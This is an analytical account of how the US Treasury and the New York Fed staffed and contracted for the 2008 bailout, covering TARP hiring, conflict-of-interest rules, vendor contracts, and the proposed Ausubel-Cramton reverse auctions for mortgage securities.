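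The office ended its first year with about eight times the couple of dozen employees that Treasury officials had suggested in October 2008, but at most a fifth of the number that Paul Light had thought necessary. Light, however, made his estimate when the Treasury still planned to buy mortgage securities, which would have taken far more staff than buying preferred shares.

Steve Wallman had worried about what agencies would lose by lending staff. The 19 people on loan from the bank regulators and the SEC in March were a tiny share of those agencies' staff. The agencies probably lost more staff time to reviewing the banks' applications.

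### How the Treasury hired

Direct-hire authority under section 101(c) of EESA let the Treasury hire without rating and ranking applicants, but the office had only five permanent staff after seven weeks. The government's personnel office also gave the Treasury Schedule A authority to fill jobs that required unique or highly specialized qualifications. The Treasury filled other posts through promotions, reassignments and limited-term senior appointments.

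The Treasury used its website to ask people to email their résumés directly, to avoid waiting for formal job descriptions. Government Executive's *Treasury increases bailout staffing, but still faces hurdles* described a flood of applications. The Treasury then created separate mailboxes for fields such as compliance, risk management and economic analysis, and asked applicants to choose the one that fit their background. Officials told GAO that this helped, but many applicants were still unqualified and somebody had to read every résumé. By January the Treasury was working on software to sort them. In December it had also paid $395 for an advertisement in the Washington Post.

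Deciding which jobs to fill was harder. The Treasury had a contractor writing job descriptions, but it discarded several because the jobs no longer made sense after the program changed. On 12 November it announced that it would not buy mortgage assets, which presumably made some of those jobs unnecessary. By 26 January it had finished 28 descriptions for an office that was supposed to have 131 staff.

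Direct hire removed only one stage of a slow process. The Treasury still had to work out what it needed, find qualified people among the applicants and check their finances. Borrowing staff from other agencies avoided most of this. Detailees were already federal employees, their own agencies knew their work, and those who had to disclose their finances had usually done so already. Treasury officials thought detailees also suited a temporary program whose needs kept changing, since they could return to their own agencies when the work ran out.

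Detailees, however, took what they had learned with them when they left. GAO therefore wanted a workforce plan that separated the office's permanent jobs from those needed for a few months. In January the Treasury had no such plan, and GAO accepted that one would be hard to write. Nobody knew, for example, how many people the bank program would need once it had finished buying shares.

GAO also needed more staff to oversee the bailout. According to Government Executive's *TARP staffing continues to increase*, it was recruiting for specific posts, bringing back retirees and seeking outside experts in financial markets.

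### Why qualified candidates turned the jobs down

Some qualified candidates withdrew when they learned that their investments could create a conflict of interest. Senior recruits had to list their financial interests, and so did almost everyone below them except administrative support staff. Bank shares that would rarely matter in most government jobs would often matter at this office, because its staff were putting money into hundreds of banks and might support the market for mortgage securities. The rules exempted diversified mutual funds of any size and holdings of $15,000 or less in securities, but someone who had spent a career in finance could easily own more bank stock than that.

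The ethics reviews also slowed the hiring of candidates who were willing to go through them. Treasury officials said the reviews could add "substantial time".

It is unclear how many people the Treasury lost this way. Dodaro noted in March that the department had not recorded why qualified candidates declined its offers, so the evidence is what officials remembered and chose to tell the auditors. This shows that the conflict rules deterred some candidates, but not that they were a major cause of the shortage.

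Pay was the other obstacle. Treasury officials told GAO that they were competing for staff with other government agencies. The FDIC, the SEC and other financial regulators wanted the same people, such as financial economists who could measure risk, and could set their own pay, while the Treasury had to follow civil service scales. A regulator's employee who joined the office permanently might have to take a pay cut to do a harder job with an uncertain future.

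The Treasury had several limited ways to narrow the pay gap. It could take a recruit's previous federal salary into account, but only up to the top of the pay range for the new job. It could offer promotions to mid-level staff. Recruitment bonuses were only for people from outside government, and most regulators' employees did not qualify for relocation bonuses because they would not have to move. According to Dodaro, these measures helped with junior and mid-level staff but often could not make up the difference for senior executives.

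Borrowing staff also avoided the pay problem, since detailees kept their existing salaries. This probably helps explain why the office could borrow so many people from the regulators while it struggled to hire them.

### What the Treasury changed

The Treasury responded to conflicts of interest mainly by asking about investments earlier. Federal rules let new employees file their financial disclosure forms up to 30 days after they start. From 17 February 2009, the office aimed to have its ethics lawyers see a candidate's confidential form before the appointment. Of the 31 people who joined after that date and had to file the form, 28 had theirs seen by the lawyers in advance. Supervisors also began to review the forms, because they knew better than the lawyers which decisions an employee would face.

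Asking candidates earlier about selling their shares meant that fewer would withdraw at the last moment, after months of work on their applications, but it gave no one who wanted to keep their shares a reason to sell. The Treasury didn't count withdrawals, so it is impossible to say whether asking earlier reduced the total.

Hiring sped up, with permanent staff rising from 38 in late January to 137 in early June. The earlier ethics checks may have helped, but the Treasury also had a clearer idea of the jobs it needed to fill. It had drafted a workforce plan in March, and by June it had written procedures for reviewing applications, interviewing candidates and bringing in detailees, as well as a process for departing detailees to pass on what they knew. It had also merged the risk and compliance offices, whose work overlapped.

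By June 2009 the office had granted only two conflict-of-interest waivers. One gave a new employee 90 days to move money out of investment funds that could have created a conflict. The other let a senior official keep bank deposits above the $250,000 limit on federal deposit insurance, which required a waiver because the uninsured part would be at risk if the bank failed. Other employees sold investments or stayed out of decisions about former employers and firms that had paid them as consultants.

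GAO tested how well this worked by reading 15 disclosure reports from senior officials. It found several potential conflicts of interest and learned that the Treasury's ethics lawyers had already identified and dealt with all of them. The Treasury did not, however, routinely track whether employees had sold their investments. Even so, the auditors could examine forms, dates and decisions, and the public has no such record for Jester.

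### How well the office performed

In its first months the office spent money before its controls were ready. Dodaro told the House in December 2008 that the Treasury was still writing its oversight procedures while it set up the program, which increased the risk to taxpayers. It had already invested billions in banks without deciding how to check that they obeyed the limits on executive pay, dividends and share buybacks. Some problems remained in March 2009. The Treasury had not told the public that it had received almost $2.9 billion in dividends, and some written guidance did not match what its staff did.

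The office had improved by the end of fiscal 2009, its first full financial year. It produced audited accounts for the year, which GAO credited to the time and effort of its managers and staff. GAO's *Financial Audit* identified two significant deficiencies in the office's controls over financial reporting, and the office accepted both findings. By October 2009, GAO had made 35 recommendations to the Treasury, which had acted on most of them. UNSW's *Government Accountability Office Reports on Status of Programs and Implementation of Recommendations* counts more than 40 GAO reports on TARP, and the one it summarizes again covered the office's staffing.

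Assessments of the program's results were fairly favorable. In October 2009, Dodaro concluded that TARP, and the bank program in particular, had made "important contributions" to stabilizing credit markets, along with the work of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. That month Barofsky, the TARP inspector general, also saw significant signs of improvement in the financial system, though he called the causes "many and complex" (reproduced in beSpacific 2009). These assessments are limited evidence of the staff's skill, because markets could have improved more because of the size of the rescue than how well it was administered.

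The office filled some jobs much faster than others. In June 2009 the investment team had 57 people and eight vacancies, while the risk and compliance team had 20 people and 16 vacancies. The homeownership team had only nine people and 16 vacancies, although the Treasury planned to spend $50 billion to help homeowners. By the end of that month 4.3 percent of mortgages were in foreclosure, up from 3.3 percent at the end of 2008.

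Much of the delay came from the Bush administration's choice to leave the decision on a homeowner program to its successor, which meant the team had little to run until the spring. But the shortage continued after the program began. In October neither the homeownership team nor the investment team had a permanent chief, and GAO was asking the Treasury to find out whether the companies that collected mortgage payments could modify as many loans as the department expected.

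## Private firms hired by Treasury and the New York Fed

The Treasury's homeownership team was small, so it hired Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to run most of the program. Fannie Mae administered it, and Freddie Mac handled compliance. By October 2010, Fannie Mae had 600 employees on this work, while the Treasury had 220 on all of TARP, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *Examining Treasury's Use of Financial Crisis Contracting Authority* (2010). Most of the people running the bailout therefore worked for companies, although the government had controlled both Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac since September 2008.

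The Treasury hired firms partly because it lacked equipment as well as people. It had no trading desk, for example, and building one made little sense for a temporary program. It also sometimes wanted an independent opinion on what an asset was worth. Other agencies had specialists but were reluctant to lend their key staff. Using contractors also meant the Treasury didn't have to find new work for employees it no longer needed. It was more likely to use a firm if it expected a job to last less than six months.

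### Financial agents and contractors

A financial agent acts for the Treasury and owes it duties of loyalty and care, much as a lawyer does to a client. The Treasury has used such agents since the 1860s. Under TARP it used them mainly to handle public assets, such as by valuing, holding or selling investments. Federal procurement rules don't apply to financial agents, so the Treasury could choose them almost any way it liked.

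A contractor sells the government a service under federal procurement rules, which run to more than 1,900 pages. Contractors may not perform "inherently governmental" functions. Before 2008, courts had suggested that financial agents could perform only inherently governmental functions. EESA arguably removed that limit, but no court had ruled on the question. The officials who chose the agents told the Congressional Oversight Panel that they had never considered whether the work was inherently governmental. The panel saw no sign that the Treasury had abused its freedom.

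By 30 September 2010 the Treasury had committed $327.4 million to 15 financial agents and $109.3 million to 81 contracts. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accounted for almost half of the total.

The first firms arrived much faster than the office's permanent staff. Dodaro listed these among the early agreements:

| Firm | Date in 2008 | Work | Initial terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson Thacher & Bartlett | 10 October | Legal advice on TARP | Up to $500,000 |
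| EnnisKnupp | 11 October | Investment advice | About $2.5 million |
| Bank of New York Mellon | 14 October | Custodian and cash manager | About $20 million over three years |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 16 October | Internal controls | First order of about $191,000 |
| Ernst & Young | 18 October | Accounting | First order of about $492,000 |
| Hughes Hubbard & Reed | 29 October | Legal services | About $5.6 million |
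| Squire Sanders & Dempsey | 29 October | Legal work on the bank program | About $5.5 million |
| Thacher Proffitt & Wood | 7 November | Legal work on loans to carmakers | About $234,000 |

Bank of New York Mellon was the only financial agent on the list. As custodian, it held the Treasury's securities and cash and kept the accounts. The Treasury held a competition for the job, though it was not required to. It received 70 bids, of which ten met the minimum requirements, and invited three institutions to give presentations.

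The bank was also supposed to run auctions of troubled mortgage assets, but these never took place. The Treasury created other programs instead, and by January 2009 it had amended the agreement five times to give the bank work on them.

### Buying services in a hurry

Federal law normally requires full and open competition for contracts, but makes an exception for "unusual and compelling urgency", when a delay would cause the government serious financial or other harm. An agency that uses the exception must still ask as many firms as practicable for offers. The Treasury did this and received several offers each time. It generally gave price less weight than experience, staffing and plans for dealing with conflicts of interest.

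The Congressional Oversight Panel analyzed 73 of the Treasury's contracts. The Treasury awarded 19 of them, worth $50.1 million, under the urgency exception, and another 22, worth $54.9 million, through competitions among suppliers with existing government-wide contracts. EESA let the Treasury waive the procurement rules in urgent cases, but the Treasury never did, and no losing bidder filed a protest.

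Most of the Treasury's early orders were on a time-and-materials basis, under which a firm charges an hourly rate plus the cost of materials. This suits a job that nobody can define in advance, but it is riskier for the government because a firm that works slowly earns more. The government therefore has to watch the hours closely.

Costs rose quickly. The ceiling on Simpson Thacher's contract doubled to just over $1 million within three months. The limit on the contract for legal work on the car loans, which also paid by the hour, rose from about $234,000 to almost $1.5 million in under eight weeks. The Treasury was launching new programs and rescuing carmakers, so these increases don't show that the lawyers wasted time. But the Treasury was in a weak position to check whether they had. It had asked senior executives to oversee the contracts on top of their other duties, and not all of them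 had the formal training.

Dodaro urged the Treasury to use fixed prices where it could. By late January 2009, it had issued no fixed-price orders since his December report. It had, however, begun to replace the executives with trained contract managers and to track costs twice a month. It had also negotiated discounts. Cadwalader, Wickersham & Taft, which became the lead law firm for the car rescue, charged the Treasury $525 an hour for partners who normally cost $625 to $1,050.

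Some of the largest payments were commissions rather than Treasury fees. The Treasury sold many of its bank warrants to the public, and the firms that arranged the sales had earned about $110 million by October 2010, slightly more than the Treasury had committed to all its ordinary contracts. Deutsche Bank, a subcontractor, arranged the sale of the Bank of America warrants for a commission of 1.5 percent, or $23.5 million. The rates don't look excessive, since the $110 million was about 2 percent of the proceeds, while Zions, a bank that sold its own warrants in 2010, paid 3 to 4 percent.

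### Conflict-of-interest rules for firms

Section 108 of EESA required the Treasury to issue rules "to address and manage or to prohibit conflicts of interest". The Treasury could therefore allow a conflict if it thought it could control the effects. A complete ban would have been hard to apply because firms that understood the financial system usually had clients or investments in it.

The Treasury published guidelines on conflicts of interest on 6 October 2008 and a binding interim rule, Part 31 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, on 21 January 2009. The rule covers contractors, financial agents and their subcontractors. A firm has an organizational conflict if it has an interest or relationship that could make a reasonable person question its objectivity. It must disclose the conflict to the Treasury, and the rule forbids the conflict unless the Treasury approves a plan to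 limit its effects or grants a waiver.

The firm must also check the managers and key employees assigned to the job for personal conflicts, including those arising from the finances of spouses, minor children and other close relatives. It may not offer a Treasury employee a future job during the selection process, and it must keep nonpublic information confidential. If a firm breaks the rule, the Treasury can end its contract, bar it from government work or refer the case for prosecution.

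The Treasury renegotiated its earlier contracts to include the new rule. To avoid conflicts of interest, it also had two law firms to complete its investments in banks. If one had ties to a particular bank, the other could do the work, and if both did, the Treasury could use a third.

Treasury officials thought some conflicts of interest were impossible to manage, such as having a recipient of TARP money manage TARP assets. Yet Bank of New York Mellon received $3 billion from the bank program two weeks after it became custodian. The Treasury said this was acceptable because a custodian doesn't make investment decisions. Morgan Stanley received $10 billion, but it repaid the money nine months before it took the job of advising the Treasury on selling the government's Citigroup shares.

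The Congressional Oversight Panel suggested that taking government money could have been enough to disqualify both firms. That rule would have been clear, but the panel also noted that few financial institutions could claim they had not benefited from government support, directly or indirectly. The Treasury would have had to exclude many of the firms with enough capacity for the work.

The panel mainly criticized the Treasury for relying on firms to report their own conflicts. Officials identified likely problems before awarding a contract, reviewed the firm's plans and received quarterly reports. Firms also sent them about 40 questions a month about possible conflicts. But the Treasury could not independently find conflicts that a firm had left out, so the public had "only limited assurance" that firms had disclosed everything. The panel wanted the Treasury to develop its own monitoring.

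The Treasury had disqualified some bidders for contracts because of perceived conflicts of interest but had never rejected a financial agent after selecting it. This may mean that its early checks worked or that it missed conflicts nobody disclosed. The American Bar Association called the Treasury's interim conflict-of-interest rule cumbersome, and AllianceBernstein, an asset manager that worked for the Treasury, said compliance would cost too much. The Treasury still had not issued a final rule by October 2010, but the interim rule was just as binding.

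In TARP's first months, Barofsky, the program's inspector general, suggested that the Treasury post all its TARP contracts on its website, and it did. The Treasury also added stronger oversight terms to some later agreements with large financial institutions, which he called "far superior" to the earlier ones.

The Treasury published its contracts with the firms, but not the subcontracts or some of the detailed work orders. The firms were not subject to freedom of information requests. In one case, the Treasury hired a small disadvantaged business that subcontracted about 80 percent of the work to a large company.

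### BlackRock and the New York Fed's vendors

The New York Fed spent more on outside firms than the Treasury did and used less competition in choosing them. According to GAO's *Federal Reserve System* (2011), an audit that Congress ordered, the Reserve Banks awarded 103 contracts worth $659.4 million from 2008 through 2010 for their emergency work. The New York Fed awarded nearly all of them.

More than three-quarters of the money went toward rescues of individual companies. The Federal Reserve's broad lending programs mostly took familiar kinds of collateral, but the rescues left the New York Fed with assets it lacked the expertise to evaluate. It put many of these assets into three companies. Maiden Lane held about $30 billion of mortgage-related assets from Bear Stearns, Maiden Lane II bought mortgage securities from AIG's insurance subsidiaries, and Maiden Lane III bought the CDOs that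 AIG had insured.

BlackRock, an asset manager, ran all three portfolios. It valued the assets, sold securities and negotiated with counterparties, and it earned $181.8 million, more than a quarter of everything the Reserve Banks paid their vendors. The New York Fed chose it for the two AIG portfolios without competition because BlackRock had evaluated those assets for AIG before the government's first loan. This saved time when the New York Fed had only days to act, but it also meant that the New York Fed relied on a firm that had recently worked for the company being rescued.

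The Reserve Banks did not always choose BlackRock. When the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond needed help with a plan to protect Bank of America from losses, it did not consider BlackRock because Bank of America owned a large stake in the firm.

The New York Fed awarded 67 of 101 contracts without competition, not counting two to which the question of competition did not apply. These 67 contracts accounted for 79 percent of the fees and included eight of the ten largest contracts. The New York Fed usually gave lack of time as the reason. One day after the Federal Reserve announced a program to buy companies' short-term debt, the New York Fed chose PIMCO, a bond manager, to run it. The contract took another three weeks to sign, but PIMCO started work at once so that the program would be ready to open.

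GAO found that these awards followed the New York Fed's own purchasing policy. The bank is not subject to federal procurement rules, which generally limit urgent contracts to a year and require agencies to seek as much competition as they can. Its longest and most expensive contracts lasted more than two years without competition, and some could have run for ten. It contacted only one firm before awarding some of the largest contracts.

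The emergency justified choosing BlackRock or PIMCO quickly, but not keeping a contract closed to competitors for years. The New York Fed competitively awarded contracts to manage a huge program to buy mortgage securities, in as little as four weeks. It could have hired firms for the rescues on short contracts and then invited bids. Its officials said that reopening some contracts would have brought little benefit. That may be true of a complex portfolio, which a new manager would have had to learn from the beginning, but nobody could know that without seeing other bids.

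The New York Fed negotiated some fees down and paid few fees from its own funds. AIG, Citigroup and Bank of America reimbursed the Reserve Banks for $257.2 million, and most other fees came from the programs' income. Taxpayers still bore part of the cost, because they owned most of AIG and the Federal Reserve passes its surplus earnings to the Treasury.

The New York Fed relied on its contracts to control conflicts of interest. These included "ethical walls", which keep a firm's employees on a government job from sharing confidential information with colleagues who might use it for other clients. The risk was that an investment manager that knew the New York Fed's planned trades could trade ahead of it. But the New York Fed had no written guidance on which protections each contract needed, and some of its first on-site inspections took place as late as 12 months into the work. In 2009 and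 2010 it used the accounting firm KPMG to check whether vendors were following the rules.

### Dudley's AIG shares and Friedman's Goldman shares

The New York Fed also had trouble with conflicts of interest among its own employees. Its code of conduct restricted their investments in banks but did not specifically bar them from owning shares in other companies that received emergency help, such as AIG. For those holdings, the New York Fed relied on section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest law.

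William Dudley, who ran the New York Fed's markets group and later became its president, owned AIG shares when the government rescued the company. In September 2008 the bank gave him a waiver to keep them, partly because selling them then could itself have looked like a conflict of interest.

This argument has some merit, because people might have suspected Dudley of using inside information if he had sold just after the rescue. But the waiver let him keep shares in a company that the emergency programs were keeping alive, even though he had a central role in those programs. The New York Fed could have avoided both problems by banning such investments before the crisis. GAO thought the New York Fed's existing standards might not prevent the appearance of a conflict in every case and recommended that the Federal Reserve reconsider them.

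Stephen Friedman chaired the New York Fed's board while he was a director and shareholder of Goldman. In September 2008, Goldman became a bank holding company supervised by the Federal Reserve, and the rules for Friedman's seat did not allow him to own shares in such a company. The New York Fed asked for a waiver, and Friedman bought more Goldman shares while the request was pending. The Federal Reserve Board granted the waiver in January 2009. Friedman resigned in May, after the purchases became public.

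Friedman's purchases looked worse than Dudley's decision to keep his existing investments, but Dudley was closer to the rescues. Reserve Bank directors did not authorize emergency loans, although some had a limited role in overseeing how the bank managed them. Directors often came from firms with a direct interest in the loans. POGO's *GAO Raises Serious Concerns about Conflicts of Interest and Inadequate Transparency* pointed out that Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, sat on the New York Fed's board when the New York Fed financed JPMorgan's purchase of Bear Stearns.

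### How firms compared with individual recruits

Firms had the advantage of bringing a whole team, with its own software and managers. PricewaterhouseCoopers began work on the bailout office's controls ten days after the Treasury set up the office. Firms were not always faster than individuals, since Jester and Wilson also joined the Treasury quickly as contractors.

It is harder to say which was more accountable. Section 208 did not cover a firm's employees, but the firms worked under published contracts, and from January 2009 they had to follow a conflict-of-interest rule written for TARP. Outsiders could check more of these arrangements than of Jester's ethics plan. Steven Schooner, a law professor at George Washington University, testified that the Treasury had entered many risky transactions "with its eyes open, and for good reason", according to the Center for Effective Government's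 *Congressional Oversight Panel Examines TARP Contracting*. He expected many of them to turn out fine, but not all.

Firms also kept the work going when people left, and they stayed through the change of administration in January 2009. PricewaterhouseCoopers helped document how the office approved investments and collected dividends, which gave new employees a guide. But one law firm, Thacher Proffitt & Wood, dissolved that January, and the Treasury had to transfer the firm's work on the car loans to another.

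The firms kept much of what they learned, which made them harder to replace. The New York Fed paid Ernst & Young $10.7 million to examine the Bear Stearns assets and then $70.9 million for similar work on AIG, both without competition. The bank tended to favor vendors that had done well on its other programs because they needed less time to prepare. In mid-2009 it created its own risk management division and improved its ability to analyze risk, so it did not rely on vendors for all of this expertise.

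The government also needed people who could judge whether a firm was doing its job. Fannie Mae made a significant error in its data on how many homeowners had defaulted again after getting help, and Freddie Mac had trouble meeting deadlines. In October 2010, more than a year and a half after hiring the two companies, the Treasury still had no written procedures for checking their work.

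## Academic economists in the crisis teams

Unlike the bankers and firms, economists were trained to work out how a program would change prices and incentives. Some held government posts before the panic, others advised from their universities, and a few joined the new administration in 2009. The project that drew most heavily on academic research was a set of auctions to buy mortgage securities, which never took place.

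### Swagel's office at the Treasury

Phillip Swagel was the Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy from December 2006 until the end of the Bush administration. His *The Financial Crisis* (2009) describes what the department's economists tried to do and what stopped them. He admitted that readers would find the account defensive.

Forecasting was part of the job, and the forecasts were too optimistic. In February 2008, when unemployment was 4.9 percent, Swagel's staff predicted that it would reach 5.5 to 6 percent by the end of the year, or 6.5 percent or more if the financial trouble got worse than they expected. It reached 7.2 percent in December. Swagel blames linear models, in which a shock twice as large does twice the damage. His staff had warned of this weakness in their memos.

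The economists did better when they examined incentives. In the fall of 2008 the FDIC proposed that the government cover half of a lender's loss if the lender reduced a borrower's payments and the borrower still defaulted. Treasury economists pointed out that the lender would receive a large payment, but only if the family lost its home. Lenders would also have reason to enroll their worst loans and to foreclose as soon as a six-month waiting period ended. The economists suggested basing the payment on the fall in local house prices instead of the lender's own loss. The FDIC declined, but the Obama administration used the idea in February 2009. In March it adopted a refined version of an interest-rate subsidy for struggling homeowners that the Treasury had developed in October 2007.

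Economists sometimes disagreed with officials who had market backgrounds, for example over the SEC's temporary ban on short selling of financial stocks (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less). The economists doubted that driving traders out of the market would help, while the officials thought it was important to stop "predatory" trading.

### The "Break the Glass" memo

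After Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, the Treasury started planning for something worse. A draft history published by Brookings (2018) dates the start of this planning slightly earlier, to a request from Paulson in February. Swagel and Neel Kashkari wrote a memo of options and revised it more than a dozen times in March and April as they discussed it with colleagues and the Federal Reserve. According to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*, Paulson took both men to Ben Bernanke's office in April to present it. They called it "Break the Glass: Bank Recapitalization Plan" because, like a fire alarm behind glass, it was only for emergencies.

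The memo assumed that banks had too little capital to absorb their losses, a problem that more lending from the Federal Reserve could not solve. It set out four options:

- buy the banks' bad assets
- leave the assets with the banks but insure them against losses
- buy stakes in the banks
- refinance risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans, which would make the securities built on them safer

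Swagel and Kashkari had in mind a $500 billion fund. They worked from an outside estimate that American financial institutions would lose $250 billion on mortgage securities. The fund was twice that size, presumably because a dollar spent on assets adds much less capital than a dollar spent on shares.

Most of the later rescue followed the list of options. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC even used the insurance option to cover a $306 billion pool of Citigroup's assets.

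Swagel says the Treasury waited six months because Congress would have refused. The economy was still growing in April, and tax rebates from an earlier stimulus law were about to reach households. He also could not imagine Congress creating such a fund unless the Treasury needed to use it immediately. Paulson and Bernanke would have had to announce that the financial system was close to collapse, and by the time they could honestly do that, it might have been too late. Conditions also seemed to improve that spring. The Federal Reserve had begun lending directly to investment banks, which appeared to remove the risk of another sudden failure.

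The University of Chicago economist Luigi Zingales, whose comments appeared with Swagel's paper, was unconvinced. He noted that six months of planning had produced three pages of draft legislation and a program that took another two months to become usable. He asked what people would say about a hurricane plan that started working two months after the hurricane. The economist David Romer, also at the discussion, wondered too why the September bill was so thin.

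The Treasury did not send Congress a bill in April because Congress would probably have refused to pass it. But drafting a fuller bill and choosing a way to price the assets did not require a vote, so the likely refusal doesn't explain why the Treasury had done neither. The Treasury may have feared that a leak would start the panic it was preparing for, but Swagel does not give that as the reason.

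### Law, politics and time

Swagel thought academics underestimated three constraints on the Treasury, one of which was the law. Some economists wanted the government to force banks' lenders to exchange their bonds for shares, which would have given the banks more capital without public money, but no law allowed this. Swagel suggested that an academic who writes that the government should "force" someone to do something should, in the next sentence, cite the section of the U.S. Code that permits it.

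Politics also limited what the Treasury could ask Congress for. Many economists said in September that the Treasury should put capital directly into banks. Swagel replies that no House Republican would have voted to let the government buy a large part of the banking system, and that Democrats would not have passed such an unpopular bill alone.

Finally, officials had little time to think through side effects. The Treasury guaranteed money market funds within days of Lehman's failure, and banks complained that savers now had a reason to move their deposits into the funds. Swagel writes that almost every action had some consequence the Treasury had not fully foreseen.

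Zingales answered that the law had been flexible when officials wanted it to be. The Federal Reserve had doubtful authority to rescue Bear Stearns directly, so it lent to JPMorgan instead. The Treasury could not compel the nine largest banks to accept capital, yet all nine did. He also objected that Swagel never mentioned lobbying, on which the financial industry spent $422 million in 2008, and that Swagel gave no sign that officials had seriously compared the costs and benefits of the options. In his view, Swagel described the constraints as so tight that whatever the Treasury chose looked like the only possible choice.

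René Stulz, a finance professor, accepted that officials had done their best after Lehman failed, but he thought the Treasury should have spent the months after money markets seized up in August 2007 preparing for a run on an investment bank. The time constraint Swagel described applies much less to that period.

Outside economists' influence on the switch to buying bank shares is hard to judge. Zingales said that pressure from the profession had changed Paulson's mind. Swagel gave the economists less credit, writing that their calls lent support to the switch when it came. By Jester's account, Bernanke, a former economics professor at Princeton, also argued for it. He may have been decisive, but he was speaking as chairman of the Federal Reserve.

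Economists also disagreed about how to give advice. Justin Wolfers thought it was a big mistake for economists to take public positions without understanding the political process. Zingales wanted them to say what the right policy was anyway, because public pressure could change what was politically possible.

### How a reverse auction goes wrong

The Treasury originally planned to use TARP to buy mortgage securities by reverse auction, in which sellers compete for a single buyer by accepting lower prices. The Congressional Research Service's *Auction Basics* explains that this suits a buyer who doesn't know what the assets are worth to their owners. The auction could also help the private market, because traders who saw the results would be less uncertain about prices.

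Lawrence Ausubel and Peter Cramton, auction economists at the University of Maryland, argued that an auction with published rules would also leave little room for favoritism, whoever ran it. The main alternative was to hire asset managers to negotiate purchases. In *Auction Design Critical for Rescue Plan*, Ausubel and Cramton (2008) warned that the public would suspect the managers of giving some banks overly favorable deals. Avoiding that suspicion was a considerable attraction for the Treasury, which had several former Goldman bankers on its staff.

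But a simple auction would have been very expensive. Suppose the securities are worth between 0 and 75 cents per dollar of face value, spread evenly across that range. The Treasury puts them all in one auction and lowers the price until the amount on offer matches the amount it wants, which happens at 30 cents. By then, banks have withdrawn the securities worth more than 30 cents, and those still on offer are worth 15 cents on average. The Treasury therefore pays twice what they are worth. If it spent $30 billion, it would get $15 billion of assets.

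Economists call this adverse selection: the sellers know more than the buyer about quality, so a single price attracts the worst goods.

### Ausubel and Cramton's design

On 5 October 2008, two days after TARP became law, Ausubel and Cramton published a detailed two-part solution in *A Troubled Asset Reverse Auction*.

The first was a separate auction for each security with enough different owners. The owners of one security are all selling the same thing, so the Treasury could not end up with the worst of a mixture. It would also buy only part of each issue, perhaps half. If most owners thought a security was worth 15 cents, they would want to sell at 30, and the excess supply would push the price down toward its real value.

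This depends on competition. If one bank owned the whole issue and the Treasury wanted half, the bank could offer exactly half at the opening price and end the auction immediately. Ausubel and Cramton therefore proposed a limit on the amount the Treasury would buy:

D = min { xF, Q − q₁ − q₂ − q₃ }

F is the total face value of the security, and x is the largest share of it that the Treasury is willing to buy. Q is the amount that owners register for the auction, and the three q's are the amounts registered by the three largest owners. For example, if x is one half, the Treasury would buy at most $500 million of a $1 billion security. Six owners register $300 million, $200 million, $150 million, $100 million, $100 million and $50 million, or $900 million in total. Without the three largest, $250 million is left, so the Treasury buys only $250 million. The smaller owners could supply all of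 that themselves, so none of the three largest can hold out for a high price.

The auction would use a descending clock, in which the auctioneer announces a high price and each owner states how much it would sell. If the total is more than the Treasury wants to buy, the auctioneer reveals the total and lowers the price for another round. Owners may reduce their offers as the price falls but may not increase them, which stops them from hiding their intentions until the end. The auction can cover several related securities at once, each with its own price.

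The second part covered securities with only a few owners. The Treasury would pool these and give each one a reference price, an estimate of its value. Owners would then compete to sell by accepting a lower percentage of the reference price. But if the estimates were wrong, adverse selection would return. Suppose two securities both have a reference price of 50 cents, but one is worth 60 and the other 40. At 90 percent of the reference price, the Treasury pays 45 cents, and only the owner of the security worth 40 wants to sell. The separate auctions therefore had to come first, so that the Treasury could learn from their results how the market valued different features of a security and use that to estimate the value of the rest.

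Swagel called the help from academic auction experts "the economics profession at its finest." He writes that the Treasury intended to try both a clock auction and a single-round auction. *A Reverse Auction for Toxic Assets*, a later experimental study, reports that the Treasury had selected a reference-price design. If so, the first purchases would have relied on estimates that Ausubel and Cramton thought nobody could make accurately while the market was closed. The study's laboratory tests of a simple version of the design were more encouraging.

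### The laboratory tests

Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues tested the proposals in October and November 2008 and reported the results in *Common-Value Auctions with Liquidity Needs* (2009). They compared the descending clock with a sealed-bid auction, in which owners submit all their offers at once without seeing anyone else's. The bidders were 19 doctoral students who had studied game theory and auctions, and each could expect to earn about $1,200 over twelve sessions.

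In the first experiment, four or eight students acted as banks selling eight securities. The true value of each security was the average of eight random numbers between 0 and 100, and each bank saw one of the numbers. In most sessions, each bank also had a different need for cash, known only to that bank. It earned a bonus of one dollar for every dollar of sales until it met that need. The second experiment pooled securities and used reference prices.

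| Experiment | Result | Sealed bids | Descending clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate securities, banks need cash | Price, in cents per dollar | 47.8 | 49.6 |
| | Average payoff per bank | $388 million | $453 million |
| Separate securities, no need for cash | Price, in cents per dollar | 55.8 | 58.8 |
| | Average payoff per bank | $118 million | $178 million |
| Pooled securities, banks need cash | Price, as a percentage of the reference price | 85.2 | 83.9 |
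| | Average payoff per bank | $3.2 million | $3.7 million |

When the banks needed cash, the two formats produced similar prices, but the banks did better in the clock auction, which let them see prices forming and adjust how much they sold. In the pooled auctions, they overshot their cash needs by less than half as much with the clock as with sealed bids. Ausubel and colleagues concluded that the clock helped the banks at no extra cost to taxpayers.

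The tests showed that a government could set up such an auction quickly. Adapting the software took a week, and the students needed three hours of training. The evidence that the clock auction is better is weaker, because each sealed-bid auction came before the matching clock auction and the students improved a lot with practice. Average payoffs rose by $183 million between the first and second sessions, so practice may explain some or all of the clock auction's $65 million advantage. The researchers had to run the sealed-bid auctions first because a clock auction reveals information that would have affected the sealed bids.

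The results for bidders without a cash need should have worried the Treasury more. The securities were worth 50 cents on average but sold for almost 56 cents in the sealed-bid auctions and almost 59 in the clock auctions. Ausubel and colleagues suggest that the extra information in the clock auctions may have helped bidders collude without communicating. Taxpayers got a good price only when the banks badly needed money, and the government was already reducing that need by investing in banks and guaranteeing their debt.

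The reference prices in the laboratory were sometimes imprecise but never consistently too high or too low, so the experiment could not show what would happen if the Treasury's model overvalued a whole class of securities.

### Why the Treasury dropped the auctions

On Sunday 26 October, Swagel writes, the auction team came back from meetings in New York convinced that the purchases could work. That evening Paulson and his senior staff decided against them. The students in Maryland were still running tests on 11 November, the day before Paulson announced the decision.

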